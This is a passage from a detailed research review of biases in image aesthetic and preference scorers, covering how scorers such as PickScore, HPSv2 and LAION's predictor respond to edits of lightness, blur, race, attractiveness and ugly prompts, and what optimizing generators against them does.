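Xu attributes the synthetic result to differences in how Stable Diffusion XL renders lighter and darker people. This explanation is incomplete, because each comparison is between versions of the same picture. The generated faces may already have been brighter than the level the predictor scores highest, so darkening them would raise the score. The 54 pictures also come from only nine combinations of scene and starting noise, so they may not represent the generator's faces well.

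Xu treats the photographs as the better test. That is right when the scorer is used to filter training photographs, but in best-of-n selection and fine-tuning it rates generated images, so a bias that appears only on generated images can still affect what users get.

Xu calls HPSv2's response negligible because its numbers are dozens of times smaller than those of LAION's predictor, but the two scorers use different units. When Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on a later version of HPSv2, the score rose by at most 0.009, so a difference of 0.002 may not be trivial. Units don't affect best-of-n selection, where HPSv2 shifted the skin tone of real faces more than any other scorer did.

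### Background, hue and blur

An inverted U for skin lightness could mean that the scorers respond to skin, or that they penalize any visible alteration. To tell which, Xu made three other kinds of edit to the same 210 photographs. One shifted the lightness of everything except the skin, another rotated all the hues by up to 30 degrees, and the third softened the picture with a blur filter or by shrinking and re-enlarging it. The table gives the fidelity index for each edit. Positive numbers mean that the edit lowered the score, and the columns use different units.

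| Edit | LAION's predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lightness | +0.074 | +0.088 | +0.012* | −0.0008 |
| Lightness outside the skin | +0.060 | +0.108 | +0.010* | −0.0020 |
| Hue | +0.032 | +0.095 | −0.040 | −0.0039 |
| Softening | +0.436 | −0.354 | +0.162 | −0.0132 |

LAION's predictor and PickScore showed no clear difference in penalty between lightness shifts applied to the skin and those applied elsewhere in the picture. Xu concludes that both scorers have a "fidelity preference", a tendency to penalize departures from the original pixels. However, lightening a face and darkening its surroundings both make the face stand out more, so a scorer that penalizes unnaturally lit faces would produce much the same results. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture would distinguish the two explanations, but Xu did not test this edit. The hue rotation did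 cover the whole picture and still lowered both scores, so a mismatch between face and background can't explain all the penalties.

The name is also a little misleading, because the scorer never receives the original and can't measure fidelity to it. Photographers and cameras usually choose a sensible exposure, so a shift in either direction will often make a picture worse, and people may dislike such shifts as the scorers do. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), participants altered pictures to make them uglier or more beautiful, and others rated the results. Participants made some pictures ugly by blurring them and others by sharpening them. Across all the pictures, the correlation between sharpness and beauty was close to zero (−0.04), as one would expect if both extremes look bad. The correlation for lightness was also weak (−0.14). Without human ratings of Xu's edited faces, we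 can't tell whether the scorers' penalty is a fault or a fair prediction of taste.

Softening had the largest effects. It lowered scores on LAION's predictor by 0.44 points. Raising that predictor's cut-off by a similar amount, from 6 to 6.5, removed about 95% of the remaining pictures in LAION's collection. But PickScore and HPSv2 both gave softened faces higher scores. PickScore's gain of 0.354 for heavily softened faces means, by the Bradley–Terry formula, that 59% of people would choose the softened face. HPSv2's gain of 0.013 is larger than the gain Shen and colleagues got by tuning a generator on the later version of HPSv2.

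The prompt may be partly responsible. PickScore and HPSv2 can penalize details that the prompt doesn't mention, and "a photo" doesn't mention eyelashes or skin texture, so blurring them away could raise the score. Repeating the test with a prompt such as "a sharp portrait of a young man" would test this explanation. The experiment didn't include HPSv3, but *Position* (2025), covered in a later section, found that HPSv3 scores clean generated pictures above real photographs with deliberate blur or grain, even when the prompt asks for those effects.

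The experiment reveals little about biases towards particular colours, because the fidelity index combines rotations in both directions. Shen and colleagues reported that HPSv2 scores reddish pictures higher and PickScore purple ones, but the index would hide such a bias.

Xu also made bodies wider and narrower by stretching or squeezing the torso in 54 synthetic pictures. LAION's predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all gave the undistorted picture the highest score. Scores had a correlation of −0.40 with the amount of distortion and almost none with the measured width of the body. But the measured width hardly changed with the edit, so the test is evidence that these scorers penalize distortion but does not show how they score body shape.

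### Does a more saturated picture score higher?

Many researchers report that preference models reward saturated colour, and the behaviour of tuned generators is good reason to suspect that they do. The direct test is to raise a picture's saturation, change nothing else and score it again. Nobody appears to have reported this test for LAION's predictor, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 or HPSv3.

The nearest equivalent uses general vision-language models, which increasingly serve as judges and rewards. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) gave five such judges an original picture, an editing instruction and the edited result. The judges rated the edit from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction, its quality and how well it preserved other details. The researchers then altered the edited pictures slightly and had the judges rate them again. The table gives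 the average change in the quality rating for about 600 pictures.

| Alteration | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more saturation | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| 20% more brightness | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Filter with more contrast, warmth and sharpness | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Black border | −0.45 | −0.34 | +0.02 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
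| Small unrelated sticker | −1.06 | −1.41 | −0.88 | −1.26 | −0.82 |

Increasing saturation did not noticeably raise the judges' ratings. The ratings never changed clearly more than they did when the judges saw the same picture twice or a copy re-saved as a JPEG. Extra saturation also had little effect when the judges chose between two edits. Increasing brightness lowered the ratings slightly, even after Huang and colleagues excluded pictures whose instructions concerned light or colour.

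These results are inconclusive for aesthetic scorers. The judges were assessing edits, so they could reasonably mark a picture down for no longer matching the original's colours. A 20% increase is also mild compared with the colours people complain about in tuned generators.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), provides evidence of a colour preference in HPSv2. The researchers generated 16 candidates for each gap and trained two generators to favour the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest. GPT-4 then rated the outputs for brightness, composition and colour. With BrushNet, training on HPSv2 scores led to a colour rating of 81.3, compared with 70.6 for PickScore. With FLUX.1 Fill, the difference was only 1.2 points.

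The study concludes that HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid pictures and that PickScore favours the opposite. But the colour ratings don't include the untrained generators, so PickScore may merely have added less colour than HPSv2 did.

The same study looked for the cause in the human choices that the two scorers learned from. GPT-4 rated 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In HPDv2, the winning pictures had colour ratings 4.1 points higher than the losing ones, while in Pick-a-Pic the ratings were practically equal. The HPDv2 result fits HPSv2's preference for vivid colour. The Pick-a-Pic result doesn't explain why PickScore favours muted pictures, because equal ratings would make it indifferent to colour. HPDv2 also contains pictures from generators of very different quality, so the better generators may have won for other reasons and happened to produce stronger colours.

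LAION's predictor learned mostly from AVA's photographs, but training on these may not make a model score strongly coloured images higher. *Image Aesthetics Assessment via Learnable Queries* (2023) reports that its model, trained on AVA, gave scores that tracked people's colour ratings rather poorly, and attributes this to the many nearly grey pictures in AVA.

### Retouched photographs

Retouching changes exposure, contrast and colour together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them, but it is closer to what photographers do. *AesDistill* (2026) trained a colour-enhancement program by imitating four image-editing models. The program raised the NIMA score of about 75% of the photographs in two collections. The average score rose only slightly, from 4.80 to 4.92 in one collection and from 5.32 to 5.40 in the other.

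The four editing models' average score was also higher than the best human retoucher's on all 12 aesthetic measures in both collections. LAION's predictor was one of the few measures on which a human outscored an individual editing model, Step1X-Edit. The 12 measures may share errors, so these results can't replace asking people which version they prefer.

Some developers already use a score to choose which edits to keep. *Towards In-Context Tone Style Transfer with A Large-Scale Triplet Dataset* (2026) describes a dataset of recoloured photographs from which an aesthetic model removes every version that scores below its original. This removes ugly colour casts, but if the model responds as LAION's predictor did to Xu's edits, it will also remove some good but bold recolourings and keep timid ones. The result also depends on which model is used. In *Beyond Absolute Scores*, pairs of judge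 models agreed only 68% of the time on whether an edit had improved a picture, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Photographs, snapshots, monochrome and anime

The available comparison of styles uses different pictures rather than versions of the same picture. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives each predictor's scores for a small set of photographs, snapshots, black-and-white pictures and anime, and shows where they rank among its scores for Baidu's own image collection. LAION's predictor gave surprisingly high scores to an anime picture and two casual snapshots. Two newer scorers, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, put black-and-white photographs at the top, and UniPercept also overrated a snapshot.

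Baidu chose these pictures to expose the biases, so they illustrate the claims but do not measure how common the errors are. The report is also inconsistent about snapshots. One passage says that ArtiMuse consistently overrates snapshots, such as photos of amateur group dances in parks, but the discussion of the selected pictures attributes this fault only to the other two scorers.

Baidu explains the high anime score by saying that LAION's training data came from communities that make AI images. That is true of V1 of the predictor, but about 60% of V2's training pictures are photographs. The explanation could still be partly right, because most of the very high ratings probably came from the AI enthusiasts. But it doesn't account for the snapshots. It also fits poorly with the small sample that Taylor and colleagues inspected by eye. All 27 pictures in that sample scoring 6.5 or more were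 landscapes, city scenes or people, mostly realistic ones. Redrawing the same photographs in an anime style and scoring both versions would be a better test, although redrawing also changes some details.

The monochrome claim is much easier to check, since any photo program can remove the colour from a picture, but Baidu does not report trying this. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models*, HPSv3 scored the colour picture higher than the monochrome one, which suggests that not all scorers prefer monochrome, though that comparison used a single pair of separately generated pictures.

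### How Baidu trained its own scorer

Baidu's scorer, ERNIE-Image-Aes, starts from ArtiMuse, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ArtiMuse*, had experts with between 3 and more than 30 years of experience write about eight aspects of 10,000 pictures, such as composition, originality and emotion, and give each picture an overall score. They added over 350,000 pictures from older datasets, for which a general model filled in missing comments. ArtiMuse first learned to write such comments and then to score. It gives a probability $p_i$ to each whole number from 0 to 100, and the score is the average

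$$S=\sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

If the model gives 60 and 70 a probability of one half each, the score is 65. Cao and colleagues relied on experts because general models produced praise for nearly every picture, whatever its quality.

Baidu then fine-tuned ArtiMuse on its own comparisons, in which annotators chose the more aesthetically pleasing of two pictures. The pairings followed the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where each round matches pictures with similar results so far. This takes far fewer comparisons than Elo ratings, which Baidu rejected. Each annotator completed a whole tournament alone, because mixing several people's standards gave inconsistent results. Annotators also had to pass a test of aesthetic judgment, so people with unusual taste may be missing from this data too.

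Baidu released ERIA-1K to compare scorers. It contains 1,000 pictures, which annotators with backgrounds in art, design or photography sorted into ten levels by the same method. About half are ordinary photographs and 23% are illustrations or anime. The table gives the correlation between each scorer's ranking and the annotators'.

| Scorer | Rank correlation on ERIA-1K |
|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | 0.29 |
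| ArtiMuse | 0.43 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes | 0.74 |

ERNIE-Image-Aes started from ArtiMuse, so its large improvement over that model must come from Baidu's extra training. However, the benchmark favours Baidu's scorer, because Baidu collected the training and test data with the same method and the same screening of annotators. The published correlations also combine all the categories. Separate figures for photographs, anime and monochrome pictures would show whether the new scorer corrected the particular biases that Baidu describes or learned the annotators' taste better overall.

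## Controlled tests on pictures of people

Any photo program can raise only a picture's saturation, but changing a person's race or making a face more attractive usually alters other things too, so researchers have used less direct tests. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized generated pictures of people for several scorers, recorded how the people changed, and compared the scores of matched pictures. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, began with human raters and then looked for the same bias in scorers and generators.

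### Sexualized pictures under PickScore

The first experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". The prompts combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 objects or settings. Three one-step generators made the pictures, and ReNO, the noise-optimization method described earlier, then adjusted the starting noise for 100 rounds to raise one scorer's output. As a control, the team also optimized a simple measure of fine detail that involves no human data. (The paper describes this control in two opposite ways, as rewarding fine detail and as penalizing it.)

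A classifier rated each picture, before and after optimization, as neutral or as having a low, medium or high level of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of non-neutral pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase, 25 points, came from PickScore with the generator PixArt-α. These figures include pictures rated "low", so they are not rates of nudity, though some published examples show people losing their clothes during optimization.

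The team also measured how much of the visible person is bare skin, leaving the face out of the numerator:

$$\text{skin}(x)=\frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}}+A_{\text{face}}+A_{\text{clothes}}+A_{\text{hair}}}$$

Each $A$ is an area in pixels. Under PickScore this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The measure doesn't rely on an indecency classifier, so it helps support the first result.

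PickScore's training data may explain the effect. Pick-a-Pic's users had no written criteria, while ImageReward's annotators had to rank harmful pictures low. An earlier audit also found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test this explanation by retraining PickScore without the sexual pictures.

### Changes in apparent race

The second experiment used prompts that describe people only by occupation, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators seldom produce a varied range of people from such prompts, so the team searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black female doctor from the doctor prompt. They then optimized that noise for each scorer and compared the person's apparent race before and after.

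The table shows Abdel Magid and colleagues' results for 1,800 starting pictures. The last column, calculated from their percentages, is the share of all the pictures that the classifier labelled White after optimization. Before optimization it was 62%.

| Optimized for | Black to White | Asian to White | Latino to White | White afterwards, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 88.5% | 95% |
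| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 90% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.9% | 67% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 24.4% | 54% |
| LAION's predictor | 5.7% | 15.6% | 38.5% | 44% |
| Fine-detail control | 10.4% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 61% |

Nearly everyone in the images became White under HPS and ImageReward, but the White share fell under PickScore and LAION's predictor. The result for LAION's predictor fits Xu's finding that darkening the skin of synthetic faces raised the predictor's score.

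Two comparisons count against the possibility that the specially chosen noise was so fragile that almost any change would bring back the generator's usual White doctor. The control turned only 10.4% of Black subjects White. When the team ran the search to lower the score, about three quarters of Black subjects stayed Black under both HPS and ImageReward, compared with only 12% under HPS and 15% under ImageReward when the search raised it.

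The race labels are less reliable. The classifier compares a picture's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of portraits of people who stated their own race. It labelled 1,114 of the starting pictures White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino, although the team wanted equal groups. Either the noise search often failed or the classifier mislabelled many Asian and Latino faces as White. The Latino results are especially weak evidence, because a third of those pictures changed to White even under the control. The Black group is larger and more stable, and an effect of 80% or more is hard to attribute to labelling errors.

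The ranking of the scorers is also uncertain. ReNO gives each scorer its own weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, and the scores are in different units, so the search may have optimized some scores more strongly than others.

### Matched pictures and occupations

To find out whether the scores themselves differ by race and gender, Abdel Magid and colleagues used three existing collections of matched pictures. Each set shows people of different races and genders in otherwise similar pictures. For each scorer, collection and prompt, they fitted

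$$s\approx\beta_0+\beta_1\rho+\beta_2\gamma+\beta_3(\rho\times\gamma)$$

where $s$ is the score in standard deviations, $\rho$ stands for race and $\gamma$ for gender. If $\beta_2$ is 0.5, pictures of women score half a standard deviation higher than matching pictures of men. The last term allows the gender gap to differ between races.

On average, 27.4 of the 30 largest gender gaps came from prompts that name an occupation. The gaps also followed US employment statistics, with higher scores for faces of the gender that makes up most of the occupation's workers.

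This is partly to be expected from a model that estimates whether a picture matches its caption. If a picture contains only a face and the caption is "a photo of a nurse", gender is one of the few clues available. The gaps were smaller in a collection whose pictures also include uniforms and workplaces, which supports this explanation. But a reasonable guess about a caption can be a harmful reward when developers optimize a generator for it. Employment figures also can't explain the whole pattern, because men's faces scored higher in a substantial number of occupations with mostly female workers, and there was no comparable group of mostly male occupations in which women's faces scored higher.

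HPS and ImageReward generally gave the highest scores to White people and the lowest to Asian people. This held even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", which suggests that the models give White faces the same bonus whatever the prompt, rather than linking them with good qualities. Such a bonus would explain why the noise search moved toward White faces. SRPO subtracts two scores of the same picture, which should cancel much of this bonus, although its developers did not test it on race.

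The bias in VQAScore, by contrast, depended on the wording of the prompt. VQAScore uses a vision-language model to estimate whether a picture shows what the text describes. It ranked pictures of White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

The matched pictures can still differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and a generator may draw some groups better than others. The team had no human ratings of the pictures' quality, so part of a score gap could reflect a real difference between the pictures.

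### Do people rate attractive faces as better pictures?

A halo effect occurs when one good quality affects people's judgment of unrelated ones. *An Analysis of the Generalizability and Stability of the Halo Effect* traces the term to Thorndike and summarizes later findings that people assume attractive strangers are happier, more competent and more successful in marriage. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed people photographs with and without a beauty filter. Raters judged the same individuals as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter.

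Mannering and colleagues tested whether the halo extends to judgments of picture quality. They recruited 51 people online and used the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 groups of four. Half the faces were celebrity photographs from the CelebA-HQ collection, and half came from a generator trained to imitate that collection, but the researchers told participants that all of them were AI-generated. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

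The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each group, so that flaws in generated pictures couldn't affect it. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences. The more attractive face tended to rank higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics), and this tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Trustworthiness was more weakly linked to rank, and familiarity was not clearly linked to it.

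The fidelity result matters more. People ranking faces by aesthetic preference may reasonably favour beautiful ones, but attractiveness shouldn't affect a fidelity ranking, since a plain face can be in perfect focus. However, the study doesn't fully separate the attractiveness of a face from the quality of the photograph. Good light and a flattering lens improve both, so a participant could rank on quality alone and still produce this result. The researchers assumed that the real photographs were of similar quality, and their main check was that none was labelled "blurry". Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

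Gulati and colleagues' method would help here. A beauty filter makes a photograph less faithful, so people who ranked the filtered version higher for fidelity would clearly be mistaken. A larger study of the wording's effect would also help, since the current evidence comes from comparing two groups with 47 people in total.

### A simulated leaderboard

The Elo ratings on public leaderboards come from votes of this kind. The expected result for player A against player B is

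$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current ratings. After each match, A's rating becomes

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

with $S_A$ equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Mannering and colleagues started both sides at 1,500 and set $K$ to 64, so the winner of the first match rises to 1,532. Winning against a much stronger opponent earns more, and beating a weak one earns little.

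One "player" was the set of real faces and the other was the set of generated faces. From each group of four, the researchers used the attractiveness ratings to pick one face for each side. In the first simulation, the real faces they picked were less attractive than the generated ones (averaging 34.1 against 67.9). In the second, the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7). They ran the votes 10,000 times in random order.

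| Instruction | Generated faces more attractive | Real faces more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated lead by 117 | Generated lead by 3 |
| Aesthetics | Generated lead by 131 | Real lead by 24 |
| Both together | Generated lead by 124 | Real lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. Mannering and colleagues conclude that the winner depends largely on attractiveness, and that a generator could rank higher on a leaderboard by drawing prettier faces.

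The simulation is weaker evidence that attractiveness outweighs a visible loss of quality. A straight line through the two combined results puts equally attractive generated faces about 19 points ahead of real ones. The participants evidently did not find the generated faces worse, so they may have used attractiveness to choose between pictures that looked about equally good to them. The published error of 0.6 points reflects only the random order of the votes, not the small number of voters.

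The gap on a real leaderboard would also be much smaller, because most prompts don't ask for a portrait. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons show faces that differ as much as these, and the two generators are equal on everything else. The generator with the prettier faces would then win 51.7% of all comparisons. That would give it a 12-point lead on the leaderboard, which can still be enough to overtake a close rival.

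### Editing 40 facial attributes

Mannering and colleagues then tested the scorers on edited photographs of faces. The CelebA-HQ dataset has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". They used a face-editing program to change each attribute separately in 100 photographs, by four random amounts, which made 16,000 pictures. The prompt was always "a photo of a face". For each attribute, they calculated the correlation between the strength of the edit and the score.

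| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |
| LAION's predictor | at most 0.31 | not in the top five |
| CLIP | at most 0.27 | not in the top five |

Edits that made a face chubbier lowered its scores from HPSv2.1 (−0.58), MPS (−0.46) and HPSv3 (−0.45). This gives some indication of how scorers respond to weight, at least for faces. Xu's test with stretched torsos could not establish how they respond.

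Several of the preference models started as CLIP, whose scores don't correlate strongly with attractiveness, so training on human choices is a likely source of the bias. Mannering and colleagues count LAION's predictor as a second control without human preference data, which isn't quite right because it was trained on people's ratings. Its scores correlate less strongly with attractiveness, which suggests that human ratings don't always produce this bias. The captions of its top-scoring pictures often mention women, but this is consistent with the result, since a scorer can give higher scores to portraits in general without favoring attractive faces.

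Among the preference models, the link is weakest for ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators put the least weight on taste. This agrees with the effect of wording in the ranking study, where replacing the fixed prompt with a description of each picture eliminated the correlation for ImageReward and usually shrank it for the others. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its network, pictures and annotators, so the instructions may not be the cause.

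An edit toward "attractive" also changes other traits, because the program learned the direction from labelled photographs, and people whom the annotators called attractive may also tend to be young, made up and well lit. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a check, scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, whose training data includes photographs. The scores had a moderate correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, both in CelebA-HQ and in a second collection with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Using unedited photographs avoids editing errors but brings back the problem that attractive people may appear in better photographs.

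They also ran a LASSO regression, which predicts the score from all 40 labels and drops the weaker predictors as a penalty increases. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, and the next label, "wearing hat", until 0.25. The label with the largest simple correlation always remains longest, so the fact that "attractive" did so adds no new information. But the gap between the two penalties shows that once the regression includes attractiveness, the other labels improve the prediction much less.

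### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues next gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran ReNO for 20 rounds to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model, trained on real photographs that people had labeled for attractiveness, rated 5,000 pictures per generator on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on PixArt-α, and from 0.49 to 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo, which had followed the prompt less well at the start.

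The average HPSv2.1 score on PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces stopped matching the request, even though HPSv2.1 receives the prompt, which included the word "unattractive". The rise may come from HPDv2's instruction to labelers that clearly better looks outweigh the prompt, which HPSv2.1 would have learned if the later version of the dataset kept that rule.

The attractiveness model agrees with human labels on only 81% of real photographs, so its rating of any one generated face is doubtful. Such errors alone can't explain a rise in the average from 0.15 to 0.87, and the published pictures show the same change. In a longer run with PixArt-α, prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face all ended up producing very attractive faces, so the prompt had almost lost its effect on attractiveness.

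The people also became younger and more often female. Of 300 faces in the longer run, 61 changed from male to female according to a classifier, and 3 changed the other way. Some of these changes may be corrections of earlier mistakes. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati et al., 2025) found that gender classifiers make more errors on less attractive faces, especially those of non-White women. The classifier could therefore have mistaken a woman for a man at first, then labeled her correctly once her face became more attractive.

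### Noise optimization and training compared

Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized images only by changing the noise, because they lacked the computing power to test fine-tuning too. Mannering and colleagues used both methods. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, and a small face generator on PickScore with DRaFT. Predicted attractiveness rose in both fine-tuning runs over three passes through the training data. They did not compare these runs with one that used an unrelated reward, so some of the rise could come from general improvement, such as fewer distorted features.

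Noise optimization and training changed attractiveness in the same direction, but they changed race in different directions. Training the face generator on PickScore often turned non-White faces into White ones, while Abdel Magid and colleagues' noise optimization with PickScore lowered the share of White people from 62% to 54%. The generators, prompts and classifiers also differed, so the choice of method may not explain the discrepancy. Still, the noise optimization results for race don't reliably predict what a fine-tuned generator will do.

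### Correcting the score for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect a score only when the prompt asks for it. To approach this, they adjust the score $S$ with the predicted attractiveness $A$:

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

A negative $\beta_0$ takes points away from attractive faces. The program chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimize

$$L=\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

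The first term keeps the new score close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one does not help predict the other. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers made 10,000 pictures with each of five generators, from prompts that don't mention attractiveness. They used 1,000 pictures from each generator to fit the correction and the other 9,000 to test it. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction lowered the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and all five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

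The method takes little compute and doesn't change the scorer's weights. But the program was designed to minimize the correlation, so these results don't establish that the corrected scores are better. If well-drawn faces also tend to be more attractive, the correction penalizes good drawing. Researchers could settle this by asking people to compare pictures for quality and checking whether the corrected score predicts their answers better. The uncorrected score is still needed when a user asks for an attractive face.

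The correction may be too weak to change the result of optimization. Among PixArt-α's unattractive faces before optimization, HPSv2.1 scores had a spread of 0.009 and attractiveness had a spread of 0.14. Assuming a correlation of 0.25 between the two, removing it completely would lower a face's score by about 0.016 points for each unit of attractiveness. Attractiveness rose by 0.72 in the PixArt-α experiment, so the penalty would be about 0.012, leaving more than four fifths of the 0.064 gain in score. This estimate is rough, and part of the gain may have nothing to do with attractiveness. The researchers did not train or optimize anything with the corrected score.

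### From raters to generators

Raters' preference for certain people may pass into the dataset of their choices, then into the scorer trained on it, and finally into the generator. For attractiveness, Mannering and colleagues tested the first step with their own raters and the last with fine-tuning and noise optimization. Their evidence for the middle step is indirect, because they did not measure whether attractive faces win more often in Pick-a-Pic or HPDv2, and they did not train a scorer on altered data. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with already trained scorers, so they tested only the step from scorer to picture.

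The most complete test concerns gender in videos. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first examined pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity. Raters more often preferred the man for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and the woman for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Neither count is strong evidence of a gender preference, since tossing a coin for each activity would give a split at least as uneven about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic.

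The scorers differed more clearly when the researchers generated pictures of men and women doing the same activities and scored them with prompts that mention only "a person". HPSv2.0 scored men higher by 0.60 standard deviations, whereas HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women higher by about 0.1. This difference may help explain why HPSv2.1 made faces more female in Mannering and colleagues' test, while HPS turned slightly more women into men than men into women in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment.

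Cai and colleagues then trained a video generator on each scorer. The original generator showed men in about 90% of its videos of a "person". The share rose to 96% after training on HPSv2.0, and fell to 61% with HPSv2.1 and 69% with PickScore. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation in the score came with a very large change in the share of men, though the training also included other objectives.

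Finally, they built two datasets from the same 2.94 million pairs of a man and a woman. The man's picture always won in the first, and the woman's always won in the second. The scorer trained on the first set favoured men by 1.53 standard deviations, and the scorer trained on the second favoured women by 0.74. Video generators trained with the first scorer showed men in 98% of their videos, compared with 65% for the second. Only the labels differed, so this is good evidence that bias in raters' choices can pass through a scorer into a generator. But the labels were far more one-sided than any real set of votes, so the experiment does not measure how much of the bias in existing generators comes from their raters.

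The same design would work for attractiveness, with the more attractive face labeled as the winner in one dataset and the less attractive face labeled as the winner in the other. An easier first step is to run an attractiveness model on the portraits in Pick-a-Pic, where people's choices are public, and count how often people chose the face the model rated more attractive.

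## Tests with prompts that ask for unconventional or ugly images

When Mannering and colleagues optimized noise for HPSv2.1, requests for an unattractive face ended in very attractive ones. A similar conflict arises whenever someone asks for a picture that most people would dislike, such as a blurred street or a crowd in panic. The picture that best matches the prompt is then not the one with the most general appeal, and a single score has to rank one above the other. In a simplified form, the score is

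$$r=a\,m+b\,v$$

where $m$ is the match with the prompt, $v$ is the general appeal, and $a$ and $b$ are their weights. Suppose the requested picture is 2 points better on match and 3 points worse on appeal. With equal weights it loses to a conventional picture, and if match counts double it wins. Preference models learn this trade-off from votes, which probably contain little information about it, since few people ask for ugly pictures. In HPDv2, the labelers' instructions also put looks first.

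### Three hundred captions made ugly

In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how generators and scorers handle prompts for unconventional or ugly images. This position paper first appeared in 2025 as *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*.

The team took 300 captions from COCO and 12 quality dimensions, such as clarity, lighting, realism and emotion, from the checklist-based scorer VisionReward. VisionReward's guidelines for annotators describe what a bad picture looks like on each dimension. For each caption, the team drew two to four dimensions at random and had Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, use their "bad" descriptions to rewrite the caption as an anti-aesthetic prompt. Ten generators then made one picture from each caption and one from its anti-aesthetic version.

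The same Qwen model judged which of the two pictures better matched the anti-aesthetic prompt. Its judgments matched those of 18 people who labelled 40 examples 92% of the time, excluding ties. These examples left out pictures that might upset the participants, so the comparison doesn't cover the most disturbing requests. A much smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on VisionReward's labels, rated each picture on the chosen dimensions without being given the prompt.

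### What the generators made

In the table, the success rate is the share of prompts for which the picture made from the anti-aesthetic prompt matched that prompt better than the ordinary picture did. Ties count as failures. The HPSv3 score is the average for the anti-aesthetic pictures, calculated with the original caption, so a high score means they still looked conventionally good.

| Generator | Tuning | Success rate | HPSv3 score |
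|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Starting point for the next two | 56% | 9.07 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36% | 12.78 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 60% | 10.21 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | The Krea team's own taste | 78% | 7.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Compared with Playground | 72% | 4.44 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 58% | 7.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | 71% | 6.54 |
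| The same, with GenEval | Showing the right objects | 72% | 6.55 |
| The same, with PickScore | Human preference | 69% | 10.68 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 99% | 2.74 |

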